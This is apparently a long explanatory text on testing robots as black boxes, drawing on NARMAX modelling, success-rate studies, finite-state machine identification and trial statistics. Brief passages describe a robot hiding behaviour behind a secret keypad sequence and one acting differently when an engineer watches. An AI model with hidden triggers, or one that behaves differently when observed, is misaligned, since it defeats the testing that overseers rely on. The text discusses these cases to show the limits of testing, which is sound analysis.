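If the cups in the robot's training data usually stood on pale wood, its policy may depend partly on the pale wood. The robot might then reach for the cup on most tables and hesitate at a black one. An investigator who wrote down only "cup present" for every trial would find the robot erratic, because the notes would leave out the table. The investigator would have to change only the table to find the cause, as the family changed only the blind. Replacing the cup with another object of the same colour, on the same table, would also help show whether the robot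 was responding to any dark shape.

No one can test a robot on every possible image. Akanyeti and colleagues reduced their robot's images to eight pixels by six, with three colour values per pixel. If each value ranges from 0 to 255, there are still about 10<sup>347</sup> possible images. Investigators therefore have to group images under headings such as "cup on a dark table", and in doing so they guess which differences the robot ignores.

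Describing what a robot does raises the same problem as describing what it senses. A list of motor commands for every tenth of a second is too detailed for most purposes, while "picked up the cup" leaves out whether the robot dropped it on the way.

### Fitting equations to behaviour

Ulrich Nehmzow, a roboticist at the University of Essex, worked with colleagues to replace such verbal descriptions with equations. They hoped their RobotMODIC project, described in *Robot learning through task identification* (2006), would supply the kind of theory Webb had found missing. In *Cross-Platform Programming Through System Identification* (2005), Kyriacou, Nehmzow and colleagues called their method an important step towards "a science of mobile robots".

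The method was NARMAX, which stands for "nonlinear autoregressive moving average with exogenous inputs". *Variational message passing for online polynomial NARMAX identification* (2022) gives the general formula, which is

*y*<sub>k</sub> = *f*(*u*<sub>k</sub>, …, *u*<sub>k−M₁</sub>, *y*<sub>k−1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>k−M₂</sub>, *e*<sub>k−1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>k−M₃</sub>) + *e*<sub>k</sub>.

Here *y* is the output, for instance how fast the robot turns, and *u* is the input, for instance its sonar readings. The noise *e* is random variation that the inputs do not explain. The numbers *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ set how many past time steps the equation includes. The function *f* can contain squares and products, which make the model nonlinear. A NARMAX model uses only a short stretch of the history that the full policy π takes as input. Nehmzow's group left out the noise terms and used polynomials for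 *f*.

To fit a model, the group recorded the robot's sensors and speeds while it did a task. They used half of the record to choose the model's terms and coefficients, and the other half to check its predictions. The choice of terms matters because there are many candidates. With 30 inputs, a polynomial that allows squares and products of two inputs has 496 possible terms. The group usually dropped a term if including it reduced the squared error by less than about 0.05 per cent.

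Iglesias, Nehmzow and Billings (2008), in *Model Identification and Model Analysis in Robot Training*, applied this to a wall-following robot. A neural network steered the robot using nine of its sixteen sonar sensors. The researchers gave the fitting procedure all sixteen to avoid assuming which ones mattered. The resulting equation for the turning speed had 29 terms, some of which used readings from one or two steps earlier. They also calculated how much information the turning speed carried about each sensor. The five most relevant sensors were all among the nine the network used.

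Five sensors picked at random would all fall among those nine only about 3 per cent of the time. The result is less impressive than this suggests, because the five were neighbours and anybody would expect a wall follower to depend on a group of sensors facing the wall. The paper also gives no figure for how closely the equation's turning speeds matched the network's.

Most of the group's other equations drove a robot instead of describing one that already worked. For Nehmzow, Akanyeti and colleagues (2007), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration through System Identification*, a person walked round the inside of a square, keeping the wall on the left. The robot retraced the walk blindly while recording its own laser readings, and the researchers linked those readings to its speeds. The result for turning was

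turning speed = −0.284 + 0.685*u*<sub>1</sub> − 0.440*u*<sub>2</sub> − 0.131*u*<sub>3</sub>,

where *u*<sub>1</sub> is the reading from the sector furthest to the left and a positive speed means a left turn. If the wall falls away in that sector, *u*<sub>1</sub> grows and the robot turns left after it. The equation also worked in a rectangular room and in one with wide and narrow corners, though the researchers judged this from drawings of the robot's path and did not calculate a score.

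### NARMAX with a camera

The group tried using vision with a robot that followed a ball. A person steered it by joystick for an hour, watching only its camera images, and the researchers fitted an equation that turned the 144 colour values into a turning speed. With the equation driving the robot, the correlation between the ball's direction and the turning speed was 0.63, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together. The robot sometimes missed the ball when it started far to one side. The researchers suspected that changes in lighting were the cause, so they replaced the raw colours with the ratios of red to blue and green to blue. The correlation rose to 0.75, and the robot reached the ball from all fifteen starting positions. These correlations measure how consistently the robot turned toward the ball, not how well the equation reproduced the person's steering.

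The equation's coefficients for green also implied that the robot would turn away from a green object, although nobody had tried to teach it anything about green. When Akanyeti and colleagues put down a green ball, the robot steered away from it, except when the ball was straight ahead. There the green coefficients were close to zero, and the robot kept moving toward the ball. The driver had been teaching the robot to follow a ball, but it had learned to respond to colours in different parts of the picture.

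This success depended on a very plain setting. The floor was a more or less uniform grey, the robot's forward speed was constant, and at the far edge of the picture the ball was smaller than one pixel. The equation contained no products of inputs, so it could not represent a rule such as "turn left if this patch is orange and that one is not". Allowing squares and products of two inputs would raise the number of possible terms to 10,585. With the original 160 by 120 pixel image, the number would be about 1.7 billion, before adding any memory. In a real kitchen, the cup can also appear anywhere in the image, at any size, so no fixed set of pixels represents it.

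Engineers still use NARMAX for systems with few inputs. *NonSysId* (2024) applies it to a pair of coupled motors with one input, a voltage, and one output, a speed. For camera-driven robots with learned policies, investigators usually measure selected features of the behaviour instead of writing a complete equation for it.

### What success rate leaves out

The usual measure is the *success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task. A *trial* is one run from a stated starting condition. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, October 2026) added measures of how the robot moved. It tested three *vision-language-action models*, which are learned policies that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Each model (π<sub>0.5</sub>, VLANeXt and OpenVLA-OFT) controlled a simulated arm.

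The tasks came in groups of ten and included lifting a black bowl off a small dish and putting it on a plate. After recording each model's normal behaviour, the researchers introduced *perturbations*, deliberate changes made to see how the behaviour responds. They varied the layout of the objects, the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the noise in the sensors. They ran π<sub>0.5</sub> and VLANeXt on all four groups of tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT on one.

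For every successful trial they measured how long the robot took, how far its hand and joints travelled, and how much its gripper opened and closed. They also measured *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, because jerky motion wears out an arm. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the position of the hand at step *t* and Δ*t* is the time between steps, here a tenth of a second, the jerk is the size of

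(*x*<sub>t+3</sub> − 3*x*<sub>t+2</sub> + 3*x*<sub>t+1</sub> − *x*<sub>t</sub>) / (Δ*t*)<sup>3</sup>.

A hand that moves with steady acceleration scores zero. The clearest result came from changing the camera angle in one group of tasks:

| | π<sub>0.5</sub> | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the changed camera | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in time taken | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Change in average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
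| Change in gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

The two models would have looked equally robust if judged only by success, but in one trial that counted as a success, π<sub>0.5</sub> dropped the bowl and picked it up again.

Each change in the table is relative to the same model's normal behaviour, so the figures show that VLANeXt's motion changed less than π<sub>0.5</sub>'s, not that it was smoother. The models may also have succeeded in different trials. If π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded at some awkward camera angles where VLANeXt failed, its successes would look clumsier for that reason alone. Comparing only the trials that both models completed would help to settle this.

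Success rate was a partial guide to movement. Across 63 combinations of model, task group and perturbation, larger falls in success tended to go with larger increases in gripper movement (a correlation of 0.56), time taken (0.52) and average jerk (0.43).

In the same group of tasks, new background textures lowered π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success rate only from 98.8 to 97.1 per cent but increased its gripper movement by 26.4 per cent. The model was responding to something that a person would consider irrelevant. In another group of tasks, the same kind of change increased gripper movement by only 2.4 per cent, so an investigator could not safely assume that the larger increase was typical of the model.

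Higham and colleagues also found that some perturbations made successful trials more alike. With altered lighting, the spread in gripper movement fell by 28 per cent for π<sub>0.5</sub> and 21 per cent for VLANeXt in one group of tasks. The policies may have become less varied, or the robots may normally have recovered from some bad grasps but failed to do so in the new light, which removed those trials from the sample. The researchers could not tell which, because they analysed only successes. Gripper movement is also an indirect measure, since a high total could come from repeated grasping or from dropping things.

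### When equal outcomes hide different behaviour

In the position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make the general case for looking beyond outcomes. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A client deciding which of them to hire would want to know how each one got it. The paper is mainly about software agents built on language models. Cherep, Singh and Maes argue that researchers should study such an agent together with its environment, by observing it and changing its surroundings.

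They state the problem formally. Let *M*(π) be a policy's score and φ(π) some property that matters, such as its strategy. If two policies A and B have

*M*(π<sub>A</sub>) = *M*(π<sub>B</sub>) but φ(π<sub>A</sub>) ≠ φ(π<sub>B</sub>),

then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test is a further measurement, taken from the record of what the agent did, that comes out differently whenever φ differs. This condition covers only half of what a useful test needs, because it doesn't require the measurement to stay the same when φ is the same. A test that reported every twitch of an arm would find differences between almost any two policies, including ones that differ in nothing anybody cares about.

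Cherep and colleagues take some of their precedents from the control of simulated robots. Seyde and colleagues (2021) restricted a controller to full power or none, and it scored as well as conventional controllers on standard tasks, though it could damage the hardware on a real machine. Cherep and colleagues argue that wear can be added to the score only after somebody has identified it as a relevant property and found a way to measure it, which is the job of a behavioural test.

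In *Comparing Robot Controllers Through System Identification*, Nehmzow, Akanyeti and colleagues (2006) compared two ways of getting a physical robot through a doorway, a hand-written program that used the laser and a human driver with a joystick. They fitted a NARMAX equation to each, then used the equations to control the robot. The program's equation got the robot through from all 36 starting positions and the driver's from all 41, so both succeeded every time.

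The researchers then fed both equations the same sensor readings and compared the steering each produced. Along one sample path the correlation was 0.078, which is indistinguishable from zero. The low correlation alone doesn't show that the difference matters, since two people can steer quite differently and both get through a door.

Tests in new rooms gave stronger evidence. In a room with two doors, the program's equation generally ran the robot into the wall between them if it started in the middle. The driver's equation used only the sensors on the right side. If they detected a gap, the robot went through it, and otherwise it turned left until it found the other door. In a closed room, the program's equation kept the robot turning left, while the driver's made it follow the right-hand wall and bump into corners.

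The case supports Cherep and colleagues, with one reservation. The two perfect scores were achieved in different rooms and at different speeds, and the program's room had extra walls beside the door. When the program's equation controlled the robot in the other room, the robot had trouble centring itself in the gap, so a fairer success test might have revealed some of the difference. Cherep and colleagues accept that a score is enough when it identifies the property of interest. A perfect success rate at one door would be enough for a robot that will only ever use that door, but it would be a poor guide to how a robot would perform at others.

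## What can be inferred from inputs and outputs alone

An investigator who has watched a robot at one door, or at forty, still has to predict what it will do at a door nobody has tried. In the 1950s, a few researchers used machines much simpler than any robot to work out how far such predictions can go. Some of their results are discouraging, but they also show what an investigator must assume before tests can justify a prediction.

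### Finite-state machines

A *finite-state machine* has a fixed list of possible inputs, a fixed list of outputs and a limited number of internal states. Its present state determines the output that an observer sees. Its present state and the next input together determine the state it moves to. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state at step *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> the input and *y*<sub>t</sub> the output, then

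*s*<sub>t+1</sub> = δ(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>) and *y*<sub>t</sub> = λ(*s*<sub>t</sub>),

where δ and λ are just two tables. Nothing happens by chance.

Imagine a toy robot with one button and a lamp. The lamp is on when somebody switches the robot on, and it lights again after every third press. Three states are enough for this:

| State | Lamp | State after a press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | 1 |
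| 1 | Off | 2 |
| 2 | Off | 0 |

Somebody who sees the lamp off cannot tell whether the robot is in state 1 or state 2. They can find out with one press, because the lamp will light only if the robot was in state 2.

### What Moore proved

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and watch its outputs but cannot open it.

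Some machines differ inside, yet no experiment can tell them apart. A second toy robot might count presses up to six and light its lamp at zero and at three. It has twice as many states as the first, but any sequence of presses on the two buttons produces the same lamp behaviour in both. Moore proved that among all the machines with a given behaviour there is a smallest one, unique apart from the names of its states. An investigator who only wants to predict the lamp can use that machine without losing accuracy.

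If two states of a machine do differ in their future behaviour, the difference shows up quickly. Moore proved that in a machine with *n* states, some series of at most *n* − 1 inputs will produce different outputs from the two. But this result assumes that the experimenter can try that series on both states. With a single machine in an unknown state, the experimenter may have to choose between tests, and the first test can destroy the evidence that the other one needed. Moore gave an example with four states and two buttons:

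| State | Output | After button 0 | After button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

Suppose the output is 0, so the machine is in A, B or C. Pressing button 0 sends both A and C to D, and after that nobody can find out which of the two it was in. Pressing button 1 does the same to A and B. So if the machine began in A, no series of presses will ever prove it. Two identical machines in the same state would solve the problem, since the experimenter could press a different button on each. So would a robot that can be reset to its starting state.

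Moore proved that no finite experiment on a machine can single out its behaviour from all the possibilities. Suppose somebody presses the toy robot's button 300 times and the lamp lights on every third press. Another robot could count the presses, do the same for the first 300, and leave its lamp on for ever from press 301. A similar alternative exists for any machine and any finite experiment.

The impostor needs extra states to do the counting, though, so a limit on the number of states rules it out. With at most *n* states, *m* inputs and *p* outputs, there are no more than *n*<sup>*nm*</sup>*p*<sup>*n*</sup> ways of filling in the tables. For a one-button toy with three states and a lamp, that is 216. An experimenter can eliminate candidates until only those with the same behaviour remain, provided the machine can get from any state to any other. For ten states and two buttons the number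 is already about 10<sup>23</sup>, so a guarantee that the search will end may have little practical value. The limit itself can never come from testing and has to be known from another source, such as the size of the machine's memory.

### Ashby's black box

In the same year W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the black box. He explained that the problem came from electrical engineering, where the box was sometimes real. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, somebody had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. He thought a psychologist with a rat in a maze was in much the same position.

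For Ashby, everything an investigator can learn from a box is in the record of what went in and what came out, step by step. In one of his examples, the input can be α or β and the output *f*, *g*, *h* or *j*. He takes a record of 17 steps and sorts it by asking what followed each combination:

| Input | After *f* | After *g* | After *h* | After *j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | *f* | *j* | *j* | *f* |
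| β | *h* | ? | *h* | *f* |

The combination of α and *h*, for instance, occurred three times, and *j* followed every time. Since no combination ever led to two different results, the investigator may treat the box as a machine with these rules. One cell is empty because *g* appeared only once, at the start, and nothing in the table leads back to it. Ashby gives the example of an enemy mine that explodes under investigation and so cannot be returned to its earlier state. He also noted that an animal cannot return to its untaught state once it has learned something, so psychologists use a new animal.

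The same recorded state is often followed by different results. Ashby describes a pendulum that swings from 30 degrees to 10 and then, a quarter of a second later, to 24 degrees on the other side. When the investigator holds it at 10 degrees and lets go, it moves only to 3 degrees in the same time. Recording speed as well as angle removes the contradiction. In his view, much of research is a search for the missing variable. An investigator who can't find it may still be able to predict averages.

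Observers can use a system's history in place of a variable they cannot observe. Ashby describes a friend's dog that cringes in a corner whenever a car goes by. This puzzles a visitor until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months earlier. Someone who could read the trace in the dog's brain would not need to know about the accident. Likewise, the family with the table-clearing robot can predict its caution from the glass that slipped at lunch, without access to its memory.

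Ashby also made clear that a record of inputs and outputs does not settle which mechanism produced it. He compared a heavy wheel, turned through a spring in a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit. With the right settings, the dial on the circuit shows the same readings as the dial on the wheel for any input. Ashby and Moore gave exact versions of a point Braitenberg later made, that many mechanisms can share one behaviour.

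### A hidden sequence of four digits

Suppose a robot with a keypad behaves ordinarily unless somebody enters a particular four-digit sequence. If that sequence is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 possible ones, an investigator who tries 5,000 different sequences has a one in two chance of seeing nothing unusual.

The 5,000 failures are some evidence that the robot has no hidden sequence. An investigator who began by thinking there was a 50 per cent chance of one should now put the chance at one in three. This is a small change for so much work, and careless testing makes it smaller. Someone who typed 5,000 sequences at random, without keeping a list, would repeat many of them and leave about 61 per cent of the possible sequences untried.

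The time a complete search takes depends on how the robot reads its keypad. If the robot must be restarted before each attempt, trying every four-digit code takes 40,000 digits and 10,000 restarts, or about a week at a minute per restart. If it responds whenever the last four digits match, the attempts can overlap. Typing 12345 tests both 1234 and 2345, so after the first three digits, each further digit completes another attempt. A sequence of 10,003 digits can contain every four-digit code exactly once. Neither method would work on a robot that locked itself after three wrong attempts.

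The overlapping version of this robot needs only five states, four to record how much of the sequence it has received and one for the unusual behaviour. A machine with few states can therefore still be hard to identify from its inputs and outputs. Each additional digit adds only one state but makes the search ten times longer. If nobody knows how long the sequence might be, the search has no end, which is another instance of Moore's theorem.

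Skill doesn't help here, because one failure gives no hint about where to look next. Ashby similarly argued that when an investigator knows nothing about a box, pressing its switches at random is as defensible as any other plan.

### Angluin's learning algorithm

Many machines do give hints, and the computer scientist Dana Angluin found an efficient way to use them. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes a procedure for working out a finite-state machine by asking two kinds of question. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, defines them for machines that accept or reject a string of symbols. In a *membership query*, the learner picks a string and finds out whether the machine accepts it. For the toy robot, this means switching it on, pressing the button a chosen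 number of times and looking at the lamp. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a teacher who knows the real one either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an input on which the two differ.

An investigator who doesn't know how the toy robot works can apply the procedure to it. She sees that the lamp is on before any presses and off after one press, so the robot must have at least two states. After two presses the lamp is still off. As far as she can tell, this is the same state as after one press, so she can propose a complete machine in which the lamp goes off at the first press and stays off.

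The teacher says no, and gives three presses as a counterexample, after which the lamp is on. The investigator adds this to her notes, along with the result for four presses, which is off. Now her notes conflict with her assumption. She had treated one press and two presses as leading to the same state, yet one further press leaves the lamp off in the first case and turns it on in the second. So she adds a column for what happens after one more press, which requires her to try five presses as well:

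| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | Off |
| 1 | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On |
| 3 | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off |

She proposes three states because there are three different rows. The row for three presses matches the row for none, so the third press returns the robot to its starting state. The teacher confirms her machine, which she found with six looks at the lamp and two guesses.

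The method works for any number of buttons. The experimenter keeps a list of input strings that lead to different states and a list of follow-up tests that tell those states apart. If a further input leads to a set of test results she has not seen, she adds a new state. If two strings have matching test results but differ after the same further input, she adds the test that separated them. She guesses the machine's structure only when neither case remains. Each wrong guess exposes at least one new state, so a machine with *n* states never takes more than *n* guesses, and the number of other questions stays manageable.

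Angluin's method overcomes the difficulty with the keypad only because the teacher supplies the answer. In an example from Kyoto University, a machine with two buttons gives no response at first, or after either button alone. The learner guesses that it never responds, and the teacher replies that it responds to *a* followed by *b*. With the keypad robot, the investigator would likewise try a few fruitless digits and guess that nothing unusual ever happens, and the teacher would have to answer with the secret sequence.

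*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner trying to identify a hidden string of *n* binary digits, where each guess must name one particular string. The teacher can answer no each time, and each answer eliminates at most one string, so the learner may need 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 questions. For the keypad's four-digit code, the equivalent figure is 9,999. If the learner could instead propose that no string works, the teacher would have to give the hidden string as a counterexample. This requires a teacher who already knows the machine; without one, somebody has to search for the string.

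### Machines that nobody can restart

In Angluin's original method, the investigator has to reset the machine to its starting state before each question. This is hard with a robot in a kitchen, because restarting its software does not put the plates back. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) showed how to do without these resets.

A *homing sequence* is a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has ended up in. For the toy robot, one press is enough if the investigator looks at the lamp before and after. On then off means it is now in state 1, off then off means state 2, and off then on means state 0. This doesn't contradict Moore's example, which concerned the starting state, because the final state is easier to discover. Moore proved that if all *n* states differ in behaviour, a suitable experiment of at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2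 inputs will determine the final state.

The investigator does not know the homing sequence, so she has to learn that too. She might first assume that a glance at the lamp is enough. Then she notices that when the lamp is off, a press sometimes lights it and sometimes doesn't. "Lamp off" must cover more than one state, so she adds a press to her homing sequence. Whenever the sequence gives the same outputs as before, she can treat the machine as back in the same state and continue with Angluin's questions from there. She keeps separate notes for each pattern of outputs.

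This procedure still needs a teacher to supply counterexamples. Rivest and Schapire proved that it finds a correct description with any chosen probability below 1, in a time that grows moderately with the size of the machine and the length of the longest counterexample. They could do without the teacher for machines in which no input sends two different states to the same state. This condition holds for the toy robot but fails for any robot that can break a glass, since no later input can restore the glass.

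A random walk can sometimes also replace the teacher. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* describes a learner who begins by giving the machine random inputs. If this walk passes through every state, the learner can work out the machine without a teacher to check the guess. The walk has to be about as long as the machine's *cover time*, the number of random inputs it typically takes to visit every state. The cover time is two presses for the toy robot and around 10,000 digits for the keypad robot, so the method is efficient only on machines without well-hidden states.

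Halm (2021), in *hW-inference of non Resettable State Machines*, showed that a later method for learning machines that cannot be restarted does not always finish. He proposed a repair and proved that the repaired version finishes if the investigator already has a homing sequence.

### Assumptions that real robots break

A robot with a camera has too many possible inputs for a short list, and physical quantities such as the angle of a cup's handle vary continuously. If the investigator treats each group of similar inputs as a single button, two inputs in the same group may produce different behaviour, and the record will then be inconsistent, as it was for Ashby's pendulum.

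Noise, such as a flickering sensor, also produces contradictions, so a contradiction is no longer reliable evidence that the investigator has overlooked a state. If she had misread the lamp as on after four presses, the table would have shown a fourth state that doesn't exist. She can repeat each observation and go by the majority, as long as she can return the robot to the same state each time.

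A robot also has too many states to enumerate. One kilobyte of memory can be in about 10<sup>2466</sup> states, and the full state includes the robot's battery, the temperature of its motors and the objects in the room. Sometimes a large number of states conceals a simpler structure. Rivest and Schapire, in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, proposed counting the tests that give different information, rather than the states, and called this number the machine's *diversity*. It can be as small as the logarithm of the number of states. For example, a robot might face a carousel of 20 cups, each upright or inverted. It can rotate the carousel, but can see and turn over only the cup in front. The cups have more than a million arrangements, but every prediction about what the robot will see depends on one of 40 questions, which are whether the cup in a given place is upright and whether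 it is inverted. Counting tests helps only when the robot's world has this kind of simple structure.

No one can act as the teacher for a robot with a learned policy. Its developers can test a proposed rule in more trials, but they cannot certify that the rule holds for every image and instruction, and they have no ready list of counterexamples.

The closed loop creates a further problem because these procedures let the investigator choose every input, whereas a robot's own actions affect what it senses next. For example, an investigator who wants to know how a robot responds to a cup on its left may find that it always turns to face the cup first.

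### Turing's challenge

Alan Turing raised the same difficulty before Moore and Ashby did, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering the argument that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He distinguished rules that a person consciously follows, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". He argued that we may be able to see that there is no complete set of rules, but we could never say that we had searched long enough to rule out a complete set of laws.

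To support this, Turing described a small program that he had put on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from these outputs to predict "any replies to untried values".

Turing suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for discovering a machine's laws. At two seconds a reply, an observer could try about 16 billion numbers in that time, or one in every 630,000 possible inputs. Turing's program was small and followed a rule, but an observer who failed to find the rule would have had no grounds for concluding that there wasn't one. His argument needed only this point, which also applies to robots. If a robot seems erratic after a month of testing, the investigator may have missed the pattern.

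Turing offered this as a challenge, however, without a proof, and did not publish the program. Nor did he show that small programs are typically this hard to work out from their replies. A program that doubled its input would need far less storage, and most people would work out its rule after three replies. Turing could choose a program whose replies would baffle an observer, much as the designer of a cipher does. People who build robots usually want predictable behaviour, and would not release a robot that reached for a cup at 30 centimetres but drove away from it at 31.

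### Regularity over likely inputs

The family with the table-clearing robot doesn't need a rule that holds for all possible images, only one that covers the glasses they own, in their own kitchen, at the times when they eat. It is therefore too pessimistic to conclude from all this that tests can never justify a prediction about an untried case, and that robopsychology is impossible.

Angluin supplied a precise version of this more modest aim, building on work by Leslie Valiant. Suppose the investigator draws test situations at random from the same range that the robot will meet in use. If a proposed rule is wrong in a share ε of those situations, the chance that it will survive *q* independent tests is

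(1 − ε)<sup>*q*</sup>.

A rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300 tests. This calculation doesn't depend on how many states the machine has, and it requires no teacher, but the investigator gives up certainty and completeness. The rule "this robot ignores its keypad" would very probably pass 300 tests with random sequences, and it is good enough for predicting what the robot will do when a toddler bangs on the keys.

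Random testing can check a rule, but the investigator must first think of one. This is easier with real robots than with Moore's machines. In Moore's theory the inputs are only labels, so button 3 is no more like button 4 than like button 9. Distances, angles and brightness are ordered, so a robot that slows down at 40 and 60 centimetres from a wall will probably slow down at 50. Nehmzow's group relied on this when they fitted an equation to their wall-following robot. For boxes too large to tabulate, Ashby advised asking a simpler question. An astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars, he wrote, may want to know whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread into a disc, rather than the path of each star.

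The reply holds only while the tests resemble the situations that matter. It fails if someone looks for the exceptions. A toddler pressing keys at random is very unlikely to enter the one sequence in 10,000 that triggers the unusual behaviour, but a burglar who has read the sequence on a forum can enter it deliberately. The reply can also fail when many robots are in use. If 10,000 households each make one random entry a day, the unusual behaviour will appear somewhere about once a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the robot then does, which the success rate in testing doesn't measure.

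An investigator may also unknowingly test a robot in the wrong range of situations. In a closed loop, where a robot's actions affect its later inputs, a robot that starts making errors can get into situations that hardly ever occurred while it was working well. Some features are also common to every test. If a robot behaves differently when an engineer is standing beside it, no number of further trials with an engineer beside it will reveal this.

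## Experiments on learned robots and what they predict

When a robot has learned its policy, a change that nobody in the room notices can alter its behaviour. This makes it hard to keep tests close to the situations that matter, so experimenters put much of their effort into controlling and recording the conditions of each trial.

### Running the trials

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, described how to do this with physical robot arms. They objected that many papers reported a success rate with little detail about the number of trials, how each trial began or what counted as success. They illustrated their advice with policies they treated as black boxes.

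The first step is to define success in advance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, move the cup around above the table for a few seconds, and tip it over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. A criterion that required the robot to put the cup back without tipping it over would have settled the disagreement. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criterion and that someone else do the scoring, which makes gaps in the wording easier to find.

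The starting conditions also have to match. An experimenter can mark positions on the table, or lay a saved camera image over the live one and move the objects until they line up. In one test, two policies each tried to fold a T-shirt five times from each of the same five arrangements. Policy A succeeded in 72 per cent of trials and policy B in 80 per cent. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the researchers had started one policy mainly from the easy arrangements and the other mainly from the hard ones, they would have seen a large difference between two similar policies.

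The order of trials can affect the results because test conditions change over time. If an experimenter tests policy A all morning and policy B all afternoon, a difference in their scores may be due to the change in sunlight. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the policies within one session, without telling the scorer which is running. Tossing a coin before each pair of trials to decide which policy goes first also stops the scorer from using the order to guess which one is running.

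Finally, the scorer should record how each failure happened. Two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray, and they succeeded in 13 and 14 trials out of 20, too close to prefer either. But six of the first policy's seven failures came from not grasping the bar or from dropping it early. The second policy picked it up every time, and failed by putting it somewhere else or moving away from the tray. These failures suggest that a bar that was easier to grip would help the first policy much more than the second, which couldn't be predicted from the success rates alone.

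These precautions proved useful when somebody reorganised the laboratory. Shirt-folding policy A had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the old arrangements. The researchers ran it eight more times from the same four, and it failed every time. If its success rate had still been 65 per cent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Because the arrangements matched, the researchers could tell that something else had changed, but not what it was.

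The episode also shows how quickly a well-supported rule can fail. The rule that policy A succeeds from the three easy arrangements and fails from the other two fits 22 of the policy's first 25 trials. After the reorganisation, only four of the rule's eight predictions were correct, and all four were predictions of failure.

### What fifty good trials establish

Suppose that a robot completes 50 trials without a failure. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on its true failure rate *p* is the value at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

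(1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 0.058.

The robot may therefore still fail about once in 17 attempts. A family that had it clear the table three times a day could see a failure about every six days, even after a test without a failure.

If a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an experimenter needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, which take 50 hours at a minute each. If the robot fails once, the experimenter needs about 4,740 trials in total. In a test of 50 trials, one failure raises the upper bound from 5.8 to 9.1 per cent.

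Most experiments are far smaller than this. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, put the usual number of trials for a robot arm at 10 to 60. If a robot succeeds in 13 of 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 41 to 85 per cent.

The same uncertainty applies to comparisons between policies. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues had robots flip a pancake and serve it, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Assuming at the outset that every success rate was equally likely, they calculated an 11 per cent chance that the second policy was actually better. Ten times as many trials with the same percentages would have left almost no doubt that the first was better, so a paper that gives only percentages omits an important fact, the number of trials.

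None of these calculations covers a change in conditions like the one in the reorganised laboratory.

### Comparing policies while the trials come in

An ordinary statistical test is unreliable if the experimenter checks the results as they arrive and stops once one policy is clearly ahead, which is tempting because trials are slow. Each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. With enough checks, a test set at the 5 per cent level will find a difference between equal policies much more than 5 per cent of the time.

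Snyder and colleagues designed a method called N-SCORE that allows the experimenter to look after every pair of trials. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and keeps betting that the new policy is better than the old one. In pair *n*, each policy gets a score *r* between 0 and 1, and the gambler's money *X* changes to

*X*<sub>n</sub> = *X*<sub>n−1</sub> × [1 + ξ<sub>n</sub>(*r*<sub>new</sub> − *r*<sub>old</sub>)].

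ξ<sub>n</sub> is the share of the money at stake, which the method sets using only earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the bets do not make money on average, whatever the stakes. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. So the experimenter can stop when *X* reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with at most a 5 per cent risk of doing so when it isn't.

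For example, suppose the stake is always half the money and the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, the money grows by half. The opposite result halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss bring it to 25.6 and end the experiment. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins.

The score can also give partial credit. Snyder and colleagues took recorded trials from an earlier study of long tasks, such as clearing a counter and setting up breakfast, and divided each task into steps. They worked out how many trials each method would have needed to compare two policies on five simulated tasks and five physical ones. If a method never reached a decision on a task, they counted it as using all of that task's trials. STEP in the table is an earlier method that also stops early but uses only success and failure.

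| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
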